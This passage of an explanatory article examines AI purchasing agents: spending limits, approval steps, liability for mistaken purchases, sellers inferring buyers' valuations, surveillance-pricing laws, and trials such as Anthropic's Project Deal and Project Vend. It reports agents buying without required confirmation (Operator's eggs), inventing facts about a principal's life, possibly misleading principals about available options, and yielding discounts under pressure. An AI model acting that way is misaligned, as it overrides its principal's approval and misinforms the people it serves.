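| $280 | $25.00 | $12.25 | $0 |

The limit helps only when the agent's estimate is above $250. Approval prevents all overpayment, but it doesn't help when the estimate is too low, because the agent never shows the traveller the offers between $130 and $180. An agent could partly fix this by occasionally listing offers it had narrowly rejected. If the traveller replied that they would have bought a pair at $150, the agent would know that its estimate was too low.

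Approval also takes up the traveller's attention. The agent with the $280 estimate would propose a purchase 90 percent of the time, and the traveller would reject more than half of these proposals. After enough requests, people may start approving requests without reading them. Requiring approval makes sense for expensive, unfamiliar or non-refundable purchases, while the agent can reorder routine items such as coffee on its own.

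The traveller also needs accurate information, and agents sometimes mislead the people they consult. AP2's approval screen helps because it shows the cart the merchant signed, so the agent can't hide the price or model number. The agent could still claim that nothing cheaper was available.

### Limits outside the model

A spending limit enforced outside the model works even if the model misunderstands or ignores it. Such a limit would have stopped every over-budget purchase in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but it wouldn't have stopped agents from paying more than the retail price or settling early, because those deals were within the budget.

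However, if the payment system enforces the limit, the model's instructions don't have to include it. The traveller could set a $180 ceiling in the payment system and tell the model only to aim for $150. The model couldn't reveal the higher figure to a seller or bargain less hard once the price dropped below it. If no seller would go as low as $150, the model would have to check with the traveller or with a separate program that has access to the ceiling. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, but it addresses both ways that large budgets led to higher prices.

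External limits can be simple. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* relays advice to give an agent its own bank account with a small balance and to turn on real-time alerts. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that Visa is building agent payment systems with spending limits and approval controls.

A principal usually needs a limit on each purchase as well as a total. If the only limit is $180 per purchase, an agent stuck in a loop could buy five pairs of headphones for $900, while an agent limited only by a $900 balance could spend it all on one absurd order. AP2's budget condition sets a total for repeated purchases, but someone has to track what the agent has already spent.

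### Counting the total cost

A limit should apply to the total cost of a purchase, which is often more than the listed price. Headphones listed at $170 cost $185 with $15 delivery, which is more than they are worth to the traveller. An agent that compares only listed prices would choose them over a $178 pair with free delivery. AP2's ceiling applies to the final payment, so it covers delivery and tax if the merchant includes them in the same charge.

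It is harder to set limits on quantities and renewals. A pack of three cables for $24 is cheaper per cable than a single one for $10, but it costs $14 more if the traveller needs only one. A music service might charge $5 for the first month and $30 a month afterwards. The first payment passes a $20 limit, but a year costs $335. A good rule would count everything the principal is committing to pay:

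total cost = price × quantity + delivery + taxes and fees + committed renewals

If the principal can cancel, the agent could count only the payments due before the first cancellation date, and set a reminder. The agent should ask before buying a service that renews until someone cancels it, because people often forget to cancel.

TERMS-Bench shows how much these extra costs can matter. In one version, the agent bought stock for a shop that also had to pay for fulfilment and overheads. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29 percent of the available profit, compared with 50 percent for the best simple program and 80 percent for GPT-4o mini. Around a third of the deals that GPT-4o mini closed lost money, even though it walked away from 66 percent of the negotiations. Because it rejected good deals as well as accepting bad ones, raising or lowering its limit would not have solved both problems.

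### Unwanted purchases outside the laboratory

The best-known unwanted purchase by an AI agent was a dozen eggs. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, described asking OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen through the grocery service Instacart for $31.43 without asking him. The eggs cost $13.19, and delivery, other fees and a tip made up the rest. Operator was supposed to ask for confirmation before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

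Operator broke the rule on approval. Fowler had not set a price limit, and a $50 limit would not have stopped the purchase. The payment system needed a record that the agent had permission to search but not to buy.

Agents can also offer to do more than they were asked. In *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache*, Yang reports that the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao asked an agent called Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and that it offered to fill out the booking form too. Such an offer can be useful if the agent waits for an answer and the user understands what they are agreeing to.

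In other cases an agent has permission to buy and stays within every limit, but misreads what its principal wants. For example, it might buy headphones that don't fit over the traveller's glasses. Such mistakes may be much more common than the few public accounts suggest, since people rarely write about slightly disappointing purchases. Visa's benchmark also suggests that agents often buy before finding out what the shopper needs.

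Software can detect that an agent has exceeded its spending limit by comparing two numbers, but usually only the principal can tell that the agent has misread their wishes. Which of these errors occurred also affects who has to pay.

### Who pays for a mistake

US federal rules let people challenge unauthorised credit card charges and some billing errors, but are less helpful to someone who authorised an agent that then misunderstood what they wanted. Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks warn that customers may be responsible for such charges, according to KSL.

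Kiplinger compares an AI agent's mistaken purchase to handing someone your card and having them buy the wrong thing. The bank sees a purchase you authorised. The comparison draws on Aaron Painter, whose company Nametag sells identity checks and so has an interest in stricter verification, but it matches the banks' own warning. Kiplinger says American Express is the only credit card provider that currently protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI. Customers of other providers may have to rely on the shop's returns policy.

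It can be hard to prove what an agent had permission to do. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines someone asking an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate even if none of them links the charge to the task.

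This can happen because the user may have given the agent access to their account weeks earlier. The shop sees valid access and completes the order, without seeing the new instruction, which stays with the agent's provider. Luitel suggests turning the request into limits that other companies can check, such as 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no passing the authority to another agent. The user would approve those limits before the agent started.

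The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of the problem. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user had delegated authority. But Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence connecting the user's request to the records of the shop and the payment service.

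AP2 provides much of that chain through its signed mandates and receipts, but it leaves the rules for settling disputes to others. Its records would help a traveller whose agent paid $260 under a $250 limit, because they would show that the payment broke the conditions. But if the agent bought the wrong pair for $170, and that pair was on the list the traveller signed, the records would give the shop good evidence that the traveller authorised it. People should therefore read a mandate as carefully as an order, even if they don't yet know which item the agent will buy.

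Until the rules are clearer, the right to return an item may be the best protection when an agent misunderstands what its principal wants. Suppose the agent can buy headphones for $160 with no returns or for $165 with free returns. It estimates a 90 percent chance that they are worth $180 to the traveller, and a 10 percent chance that it has misunderstood and they are worth only $80. Without returns, the expected surplus is 0.9 × $20 − 0.1 × $80 = $10. With free returns, the traveller can send back an unsuitable pair, so the expected surplus is 0.9 × $15 = $13.50, minus the trouble of a possible return. The agent should usually pay the extra $5, and a right of return is worth more when the agent is less sure what the traveller wants.

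## How sellers can read a principal's valuation

A right of return protects a traveller who ends up with the wrong headphones, but it doesn't help one who pays $179 for the right pair, because they would still rather keep the headphones than take the refund.

Suppose a shop can supply the headphones for $100 and charges everyone $150. The traveller, who would pay up to $180, gains $30 and the shop gains $50. If the shop learns that the traveller would pay $180, it can charge $179. The traveller still buys, but now gains $1 while the shop gains $79. The total gain is still $80, but $29 of it has moved from the traveller to the shop.

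A seller could learn from the way the agent shops that the traveller is willing to pay $180, even if the agent never says so. This is called preference leakage. It does little harm when another shop sells the same pair for $150 and the agent checks there. It is more dangerous when products are hard to compare, or when an agent accepts the first reasonable offer.

Some buyers gain when a seller can tell them apart. Suppose shoppers' valuations are spread evenly between $100 and $300, and the shop has no competitors. Its most profitable single price is $200, which is too high for the traveller.

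| What the shop knows | Price for the traveller | Traveller's surplus | Surplus of a shopper who would pay $280 | Shop's average profit per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | $200 | $0 (no sale) | $80 | $50 |
| Each valuation to within a $50 band | $150 | $30 | $30 | $78 |
| Each valuation exactly | Just under $180 | Almost $0 | Almost $0 | $100 |

A rough estimate helps the traveller here, because the shop lowers its price to win the sale, but it hurts the shopper who would pay $280. Shoppers' average surplus falls from $25 to about $20, and then to almost nothing when the shop knows everyone's valuation exactly.

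Sellers already personalise prices without help from purchasing agents. Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026) reports that online shoppers are increasingly likely to see different prices from one another. Shiller found in 2020 that browsing histories alone were highly effective for estimating what people would pay. In 2023, Dubé and Misra found that personalised pricing raised sellers' profits substantially, with mixed effects on consumers.

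### The headphone shop experiment

In *When Agents Shop for You*, the marketing researchers Soogand Alavi and Salar Nozari tested how much an agent's conversation with a seller reveals. They ran 720 conversations in which one AI agent shopped for wireless headphones and another sold them.

In half of the conversations, the buyer's agent received a description of its principal but no dollar figure. Alavi and Nozari wrote six of these profiles and assigned each a valuation. The $50 profile described a graduate student on a very tight budget, the $200 profile a consultant who flew often, and the $500 profile an audiophile with an expensive home system. In the other half, the agent received one of the same six amounts as a maximum budget, with no profile and strict instructions to keep the number confidential.

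The seller's agent had five pairs in stock, from $49.99 to $399.99. It could give a discount of up to 10 percent to a buyer who asked, and had instructions not to push expensive models or bring up the buyer's budget. After up to four exchanges, a third agent read the transcript and estimated the most the buyer would pay. This agent had no price list, but it could see any prices the other two had mentioned.

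The table shows the average estimates, along with two further tests of the profiles. Each average comes from about 60 conversations.

| Intended valuation | Confidential number | Profile | Profile, with personal details cut from the transcript | Profile written without financial words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $111 | $88 | $91 | $142 |
| $100 | $155 | $104 | $112 | $130 |
| $150 | $185 | $163 | $173 | $171 |
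| $200 | $185 | $260 | $241 | $215 |
| $300 | $211 | $377 | $366 | $236 |
| $500 | $222 | $510 | $486 | $520 |
| Slope | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

The slope is how much the estimate rises, on average, when the intended valuation rises by a dollar. The estimate rose by a dollar with a profile but by only 21 cents with a confidential number, so in the second case the seller would learn little about how buyers differed.

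The estimates were inexact despite the slope of 1.00. With a profile, they were off by $48 on average, and only 58 percent came within 25 percent of the intended amount. They also depended on the prices in the conversation. When the researchers deleted all dollar amounts from the transcripts, the third agent still ranked the six profiles correctly, but it estimated the audiophile's limit at $1,390.

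### Role coherence

Alavi and Nozari call the mechanism role coherence, meaning that an agent that represents a particular kind of person shops as that person would. The student's agent asked whether going from $50 to $90 made sense. The audiophile's agent asked about technical details such as driver impedance and didn't object to a price of $399.99.

The seller might have recognised a student and assumed that students have little money. To test this, the researchers had another model remove occupations, lifestyles, possessions and financial circumstances from the transcripts but keep the product questions and reactions to prices. The slope fell only to 0.93. When they instead rewrote the profiles to remove words such as "budget" and "afford", the slope fell to 0.85. The student's agent became less resistant to higher prices, which suggests that some of the signal came from what the profile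 said about money.

Alavi and Nozari argue that a confidentiality instruction cannot keep sellers from inferring a principal's valuation. The instruction can forbid an agent to state a number, but an agent that has only a profile of its principal has no number to state. It reveals the valuation through the questions it asks and the prices it hesitates over, and it cannot shop well for the principal without doing both.

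### How far the result goes

The experiment did not measure any real person's willingness to pay. Alavi and Nozari decided that the consultant would pay $200, and the third agent's estimates roughly matched that figure. A real consultant might pay $80 or $400. The study therefore shows that information in a profile can reach the seller through the agent's behaviour, but not how well the profile predicts what its owner would pay. The digital twin results described earlier are a reason for caution, because models given only demographic facts about people were poor at predicting how one person's answers would differ from another's.

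Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the agent reading the transcript probably associated the same habits with students and audiophiles as the shopping agent did. Alavi and Nozari expect other models to behave similarly because they think models trained on human writing learn to imitate particular kinds of people. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Three variants of the $300 profile also produced quite different average estimates of $290, $386 and $480.

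Headphones may be an unusually easy case. The shop's five prices were fairly close to the intended valuations, so the reader could learn a lot just from which pair the buyer was considering. A human shopper who asks about the $400 pair gives away much the same information. The experiment had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show whether delegating to an agent makes leakage worse.

The claim about confidentiality instructions also needs a more direct test. The researchers never gave an agent both a profile and an instruction to conceal what its principal would pay. Such an agent might learn to ask about every model and avoid reacting to prices. The researchers instead tested editing the transcript afterwards, and the sample edits left some obvious clues. The agent for the $100 profile still asked for "nothing too fancy", and the audiophile's still mentioned "serious listening".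 Hiding a number probably isn't enough, but "cannot" is too strong.

### Whether sellers could profit from it

The seller in the experiment never used the estimates to set a price, so the study doesn't measure how much money a principal would lose. A rough calculation suggests that the estimates would be valuable. Suppose six shoppers value the same pair at the six intended amounts, and the pair costs nothing to supply. A shop charging everyone the same price could earn at most $600, for instance by selling to three of them at $200.

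All six average estimates from the profile conversations were too high, so a shop that charged them in full would sell nothing. If it charged each shopper 24 percent less than the estimate, five would buy and it would earn about $1,075. With the estimates from the confidential-number conversations, the shop would earn only about $670, even with the best percentage adjustment. These figures exaggerate the gain, because individual estimates vary around the averages and some would lead the shop to charge too much.

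Language models have so far been surprisingly bad at using knowledge of a buyer's limit. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain against copies of themselves over cheap goods such as rice and soap. When the seller knew the buyer's exact limit and the buyer knew only a range for the seller's, the buyer still got 58 to 70 percent of the available surplus. When both knew both limits, the buyer got 50 to 56 percent. Agents that didn't know the other side's exact limit opened with very ambitious offers, while those that did opened with more moderate offers and conceded more.

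*PrefBench* (Lei, 2026) found a similar weakness in AI sellers of car options. The sellers could see a buyer's age group, income group and intended use of the car, but not the buyer's valuation. Three models reached a deal in more than 99 percent of negotiations, nearly always on their first offer, and the best of them earned an average of $6,749 per negotiation. A simple program that started with a high price and lowered it in steps reached a deal in only 73 percent, but averaged $14,774 per negotiation.

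Principals shouldn't rely on this weakness. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model to maximise its profit as a seller, and it moved prices in its own favour by 35 to 47 percent of the available surplus. In one version, the average price was above the buyer's limit. A shop could also use a language model only to estimate what the buyer will pay, and let ordinary software set the price.

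### What a series of offers reveals

A seller can also learn a buyer's valuation by bargaining. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), the most successful sellers opened far above cost and came down gradually, so each buyer's resistance determined the price. Buyers revealed what they would pay when they conceded quickly.

If the traveller's agent offers $140, then $165, then $175, the shrinking steps suggest a limit near $180. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, tested how well software could make this inference, using 3,000 simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. Three prediction programs came within $300 of the hidden budget, or 5 percent of the range, about 82 to 83 percent of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been that close about 10 percent of the time.

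Rani then added random amounts to the agent's offers, with the largest changes in the early rounds. This cut the programs' success rate to between 33 and 40 percent. However, the share of negotiations ending in a deal also fell from 97.0 to 90.4 percent, and reaching agreement took about 1.4 times as long. If a typical deal leaves the traveller with $30 of surplus, the lost deals cost about $2 per negotiation. Adding the random amounts is worthwhile if it stops sellers from raising the price by more than $2.

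However, the original agent was unusually easy to read because it followed a fixed formula that ended with an offer of its entire budget. The prediction programs also only observed negotiations, whereas a real seller could make offers designed to test the buyer's limit and compare several negotiations with the same agent.

### Hiding the principal from the seller

Before AI agents existed, economists were already studying buyers who hide information from sellers. *Learning From Social Interactions* (2026) describes earlier models in which buyers hide their purchase records or pay for technology that conceals their valuation. Alavi and Nozari propose three defences for purchasing agents but tested none of them.

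An anonymising intermediary would turn the principal's description into a generic request before it reached the agent that talks to the seller. "A consultant who flies every week" might become "noise-cancelling headphones, comfortable for six hours". The seller learns less, but so does the shopping agent, which may no longer know that the traveller wears glasses or needs to fit the case in a small bag. The requested features can also reveal that the principal would pay more, since few people on tight budgets ask for studio-quality sound. Removing that request would defeat the purpose of the purchase.

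An agent could rotate profiles, presenting a different persona from one session to the next. If the personas were unrelated to the principal, a seller could learn nothing from them. But a traveller whose agent poses as a student may get advice about cheap headphones for the library, and one whose agent poses as an audiophile may get a higher price. Always posing as a student would work only until sellers noticed that everyone was doing it. Rotating profiles would also give a shop that remembers its customers a less useful record of what the traveller likes.

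Pooling would route many buyers through a shared service, so that no seller could link a conversation to a particular person or build up a profile of them over several visits. A seller could still set the price during the conversation, and might charge more if the agent seemed unconcerned about money. To prevent that, the pool would have to ask for one price for all its members. Members would then give up individual advice and bargaining, and those who would have received a low personal price might pay more.

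A simpler approach would be to split the work between two programs. One could send every shop the same questions about every model, and the other, which has information about the traveller, could compare the answers in private. The shop would see only the final choice. This should reduce personalisation only slightly when the shop publishes full specifications and fixed prices. It works less well when the traveller needs advice, because useful follow-up questions differ from one traveller to another.

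A less ambitious approach is to check the agent's messages before it sends them. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a filter for company purchasing that would block a message revealing, for example, that the buyer has almost run out of a component. Such a filter should catch agents that state their budget and then overpay, but it would miss an innocent-looking question about driver impedance.

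### When the buyer's own agent responds to wealth

A seller may not need to estimate a principal's valuation if the agent spends more for richer people. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, gave 13 models access to invented users' profiles or emails and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance plans and graduate programmes. The requests and options were identical, but eight models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 on flights and $284 a month on insurance.

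Wealthier people may want better seats, so recommending more expensive ones to them doesn't prove that the agent served them badly. But some models still responded to signs of wealth when the user asked for the cheapest option. In one case, an agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket to a user who wanted the most affordable fare, though a $91 ticket was available. An airline that lists both fares can collect the extra $510 without knowing anything about the passenger.

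The effect of withholding information depended on which details were blocked. Blocking financial details reduced the gaps on flights from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. But blocking employment details raised GPT-5.5's gap on insurance from $122 to $171 a month, apparently because the model gave more weight to the financial details it still had. An agent that books flights should therefore not have access to bank statements unless the principal wants their wealth to affect the choice. The principal can still tell the agent that they prefer business class.

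### Rules on personalised pricing

US states and cities have begun to restrict what they call surveillance pricing, using personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act was the first law to require a prominent notice, according to *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (Bershteyn, Lent and colleagues, 2026). A federal judge upheld the requirement against a free-speech challenge from industry groups, according to MultiState's *Surveillance Pricing Laws*.

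Newer laws go further. *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) describes the three laws that states passed in 2026, and *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) covers the bill that New York City's council approved in November.

| Place | Main rule | Covers headphones? | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Businesses must disclose algorithmic prices based on personal data | Yes | Already in force |
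| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services may not use personal data to raise prices of untaxed food | No | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers may not set personalised prices, with exceptions | Yes | February 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody may set personalised prices for groceries and many household goods, with exceptions | No | August 2027 |
| New York City | Businesses may not set personalised prices, with exceptions | Yes | One year after the bill becomes law |

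The city's bill was still awaiting the mayor's signature on 14 November, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a milder policy in August that would require disclosure in some circumstances. New York's state legislature passed a broader ban, the One Fair Price Act, in June. PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes* reports that if the act becomes law, penalties could reach $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones.

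Alavi and Nozari argue that rules about disclosed data can't apply to role coherence, because the principal never discloses a valuation. New Jersey's law looks broad enough to apply, at least for groceries, because its definition of personal data includes data "derived, or inferred from other data", which would probably cover an estimate based on an agent's questions. Connecticut's law covers headphones, but it applies to personal data that the seller has collected through technology. It is unclear whether an agent's side of a conversation counts as such data, or whether a price reached by bargaining is a personalised price.

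Exceptions for discounts could also weaken these laws. Connecticut lets a retailer offer a discount to attract or keep a customer if it prominently posts the discount and its terms. A shop might list the headphones at $250 and look for a permissible reason to offer the traveller $71 off. Having to post the terms would make it harder to tailor a discount to one person.

Personalised prices are hard to detect, as witnesses told a US Senate committee in August, because a shopper normally sees only their own. A purchasing agent could help detect them by asking for the price of the same pair twice, once with the traveller's profile and once without, and keeping both quotes. If the shop asked for $179 the first time and $150 the second, the traveller could buy at the lower price and would have some evidence for a complaint.

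## Trials in which agents traded for people

Nearly all the agents in the experiments described so far shopped for simulated people or for nobody in particular. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell its employees' belongings, and the employees then handed over the goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is one of the few published accounts of agents trading for real people who were affected by the outcome.

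### How Project Deal worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered. Each started with $100 and later received a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent earned from sales and minus what it spent.

Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. The agents then met on Slack, a workplace chat program, where software gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. From then on, the agents never consulted their principals, even to approve a purchase. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way.

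Four markets ran at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the four markets counted, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't find out which it was until they had filled in a survey about all four.

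In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. That averages about 2.7 purchases per person, at roughly $22 each.

### What a ten-minute interview captured

Claude had to guess what its principal would pay for most of the items listed. A participant who wanted a bike could tell Claude what they would pay for one, but participants could not have priced 500 items in ten minutes, and the listings included things like a lab-grown ruby and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

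One agent bought its principal the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste very well, but willingness to pay also depends on what a person already has. A second identical snowboard may be worth little more to him than its resale price. Asking him what he owned would probably have prevented the purchase.

Other agents filled gaps in their instructions in stranger ways. One employee told her agent to spend up to $5 on a present for itself, and it bought ping-pong balls for $3. She had set the price limit, but the choice of item came entirely from the model's default preferences. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it had started playing a human. The claim did no harm, but an agent that invents facts about its principal's life could also invent a preference.

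An agent can also be too open about what it does know. A participant called Rowan wanted a bike, and Rowan's agent began by telling every seller in the market that it had up to $100 to spend. A seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, and they settled on $65. One deal isn't enough to tell whether the announcement raised the price, but Rowan would have done better to keep the budget private.

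Project Deal had no separate record of what participants wanted, so it can't show how often the agents guessed wrong. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel with employees in six offices, came closer to measuring this. Each person brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. The agent's ranking put any given pair of those books in the same order as its principal's 61 percent of the time.

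Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would score 50 percent, so the agents were only about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. Suppose an agent has to pick one of two books, one worth $10 more to its principal than the other. Compared with always getting the worse book, the principal would gain $5 on average from a coin toss, $6.10 from this agent, and $10 from an agent that knew the principal's taste. The agent would probably do better than this when the difference was large, because it is more likely to make mistakes between books the person likes almost equally.

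According to Anthropic, the agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about their principals. A longer interview might therefore help more than better bargaining. But Project Swap's rankings don't show how much anyone would have paid for a book.

### Whether it helped to ask for tough bargaining

Some participants in Project Deal wanted their agents to be friendly to colleagues, while others asked for tough tactics such as opening with a very low offer. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out those who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

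Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for the asking prices, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell their items. Aggressive buyers paid an average of 56 cents more per item, a difference that was also not significant.

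The numbers a principal gives an agent may matter more than instructions about style, because an asking price gives the agent a starting point, while "be tough" adds no information about what the item is worth. The evidence for this is weak, partly because people chose their own style, and those with more valuable things to sell may have been keener to bargain hard. The estimate for buyers is also imprecise. Its p-value implies a margin of error of almost $4 in either direction, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3 an item, more than a better model saved them.

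Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), found that instructions mattered a great deal and better models made little difference. Participants wrote instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. Without a deal, the seller would get $18,000 from a trade-in and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so there was always $4,000 to divide. Participants could rehearse without limit before submitting their instructions, and a larger surplus earned them a larger bonus. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended systematically on who had written the instructions.

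In the car experiment, everyone knew exactly what a deal was worth, so the instructions could add only strategy, which people had time to refine. A remark about style in a ten-minute interview, as in Project Deal, is a much smaller intervention. Project Swap somewhat supports Project Deal's finding. Anthropic re-ran the project's book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions to how well agents negotiated.

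### What a better model was worth

The two mixed markets let Anthropic compare Opus and Haiku working for the same people with the same instructions. In the table, the p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
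| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The gap was sometimes much larger for individual items. A Haiku agent sold the folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

The average item cost about $20, so a buyer with Opus saved roughly 12 percent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2 percent more in the simulated retail negotiations described earlier. Negotiating skill may matter more for second-hand goods because they have no list price. Part of the 12 percent may also come from Opus agents finding better opportunities, since the comparison covers only items that sold, and buyers and sellers were not randomly paired.

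For a person who made 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales, having Haiku instead of Opus would cost about $14 in worse prices. The value of the two extra deals is harder to estimate, because an extra purchase helps only if the item is worth more to the principal than its price, and Anthropic's only measure of that was what people had said in the interview.

### Whether people noticed

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the goods they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

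The survey was too small to establish that. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. If 61 percent of all users really did prefer their Opus results, as in this sample, a survey of this size would detect that preference less than one time in five. The satisfaction ratings are consistent with anything from a slight preference for Haiku to a 0.7-point advantage for Opus.

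The 11 people who preferred their Haiku results may also have been right. The markets produced different sets of purchases, and overpaying by $2.45 for something you love is better than getting a bargain on something you don't want. Surplus depends on how much a person values an item as well as on its price, and an overall ranking reflects both.

The fairness scores are even less informative about surplus. If the bike was worth $90 to the buyer and $30 to the seller, both sides gained at $38 and at $65. Both prices could seem fair, but the buyer's surplus was $52 at the lower price and $25 at the higher one. An average of 4 could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions.

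Participants also filled in the survey before they exchanged anything. The market whose trades were carried out used only Opus, so no one received an item that a Haiku agent had bought. Participants were judging lists of purchases, which may not reveal problems such as a bike being the wrong size.

### What satisfaction can reveal

In a satisfaction survey, principals can report only the mistakes they notice. Here are four ways an agent could fail the traveller who values a pair of headphones at $180.

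| The agent's mistake | What it does | Cost to the traveller | Would a satisfaction survey catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the headphones at $220 | Buys them at $210 | $30 | Probably, if the traveller looks at the price |
| Values the headphones at $130 | Passes on them at $150 | $30 | Unlikely, because there is no purchase to rate |
| Overvalues battery life | Buys the 30-hour pair for $170 instead of the 20-hour pair for $140 | $10 | Only if the traveller sees both offers |
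| Accepts the first price | Pays $175 when the seller would take $140 | $35 | Only if the traveller learns what the seller would have taken |

Only the first mistake leaves the traveller with something they would rather not have bought. To notice any of the others, they would need to know what else was possible. Project Deal's participants had more information about this than ordinary shoppers, because they saw the results of all four markets, while a shopper with a single agent sees only what that agent did.

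Satisfaction also depends on things other than the purchase. Legal scholars at the University at Buffalo (2026) write that shoppers want to feel in control and are less satisfied when they can't understand why an AI recommended something. Shoppers might therefore rate a bad purchase higher than a good one if the agent explained only the bad one well.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared which kind of AI help people liked with how much they gained from it. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers assigned each player a private value for each colour, so they could calculate everyone's surplus exactly. Each person played one game with an advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that made moves the player could not overrule. All three used the same model,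 and players could choose to play any turn without help.

Afterwards, 44 percent said they would choose the advisor again, and 19 percent said they would choose the delegate. Yet groups with the delegate obtained 8.4 percentage points more of the possible surplus than groups without AI, while groups with the advisor obtained 0.6 points more. Players often changed or ignored the advisor's suggestions and made cautious, even-handed swaps instead.

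The delegate's advantage was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment. The model also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider its advice. The result is consistent with the simulated negotiations in which agents did better by consulting their users. Those agents had to learn their users' preferences by asking, whereas the chip game fixed the values in advance, so the players had little to add.

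The fact that people like the advisor is poor evidence that it trades better. But they may value control for its own sake, in which case the advisor could be the right choice even if it earns them less.

The same caution applies to Project Deal's most commercially promising result, that 46 percent of participants said they would pay for a similar service. The question was hypothetical, and the participants were volunteers who worked for the company that ran the trial. They had also had fun. Rowan, for example, asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy and got one. Enjoyment is a real benefit, but it might not last through a year of routine purchases.

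The goods were also cheap. Few people would check whether they had overpaid by $2.45 for a $20 item. Overpaying by the same 12 percent for a $20,000 car would come to $2,400, and many buyers would look up other prices and might notice. Nobody knows whether the percentage would hold for cars, which have well-known market prices.

### When the other side tries to win

Everyone in Project Deal traded with colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market competitive. Its earlier trials of an AI shopkeeper tested whether an agent can keep to its principal's interests when people pressure it. The agent in those trials was mainly a seller, so they provide little evidence about how well an agent learns its principal's preferences.

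In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which ran in early 2025, the older model Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's office under the name Claudius. Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discount codes to anyone who asked politely. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers were staff and could therefore get the staff discount, Claudius agreed and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

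Claudius also failed to act when a customer clearly stated their willingness to pay. The customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind.

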